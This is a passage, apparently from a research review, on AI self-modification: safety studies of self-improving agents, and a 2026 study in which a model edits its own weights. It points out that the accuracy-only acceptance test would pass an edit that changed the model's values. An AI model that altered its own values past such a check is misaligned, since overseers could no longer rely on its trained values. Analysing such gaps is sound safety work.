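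*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) also keeps the editor and editing procedure fixed while examining whether safety failures persist as an agent changes. This makes the cause of a failure easier to identify, but it leaves out agents that rewrite the standard by which they accept changes.

The most literal self-modification so far involves a model's weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed its own mistakes and edited the weights behind them, without further training. One edit raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it hadn't seen. Editing weights could in principle alter a model's trained values, which editing a prompt leaves in place. In one version of the procedure, the model tested each edit on practice problems, then could submit or withdraw it. The test measured accuracy, so an edit that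 changed the model's values without making its answers to those problems worse would have passed.
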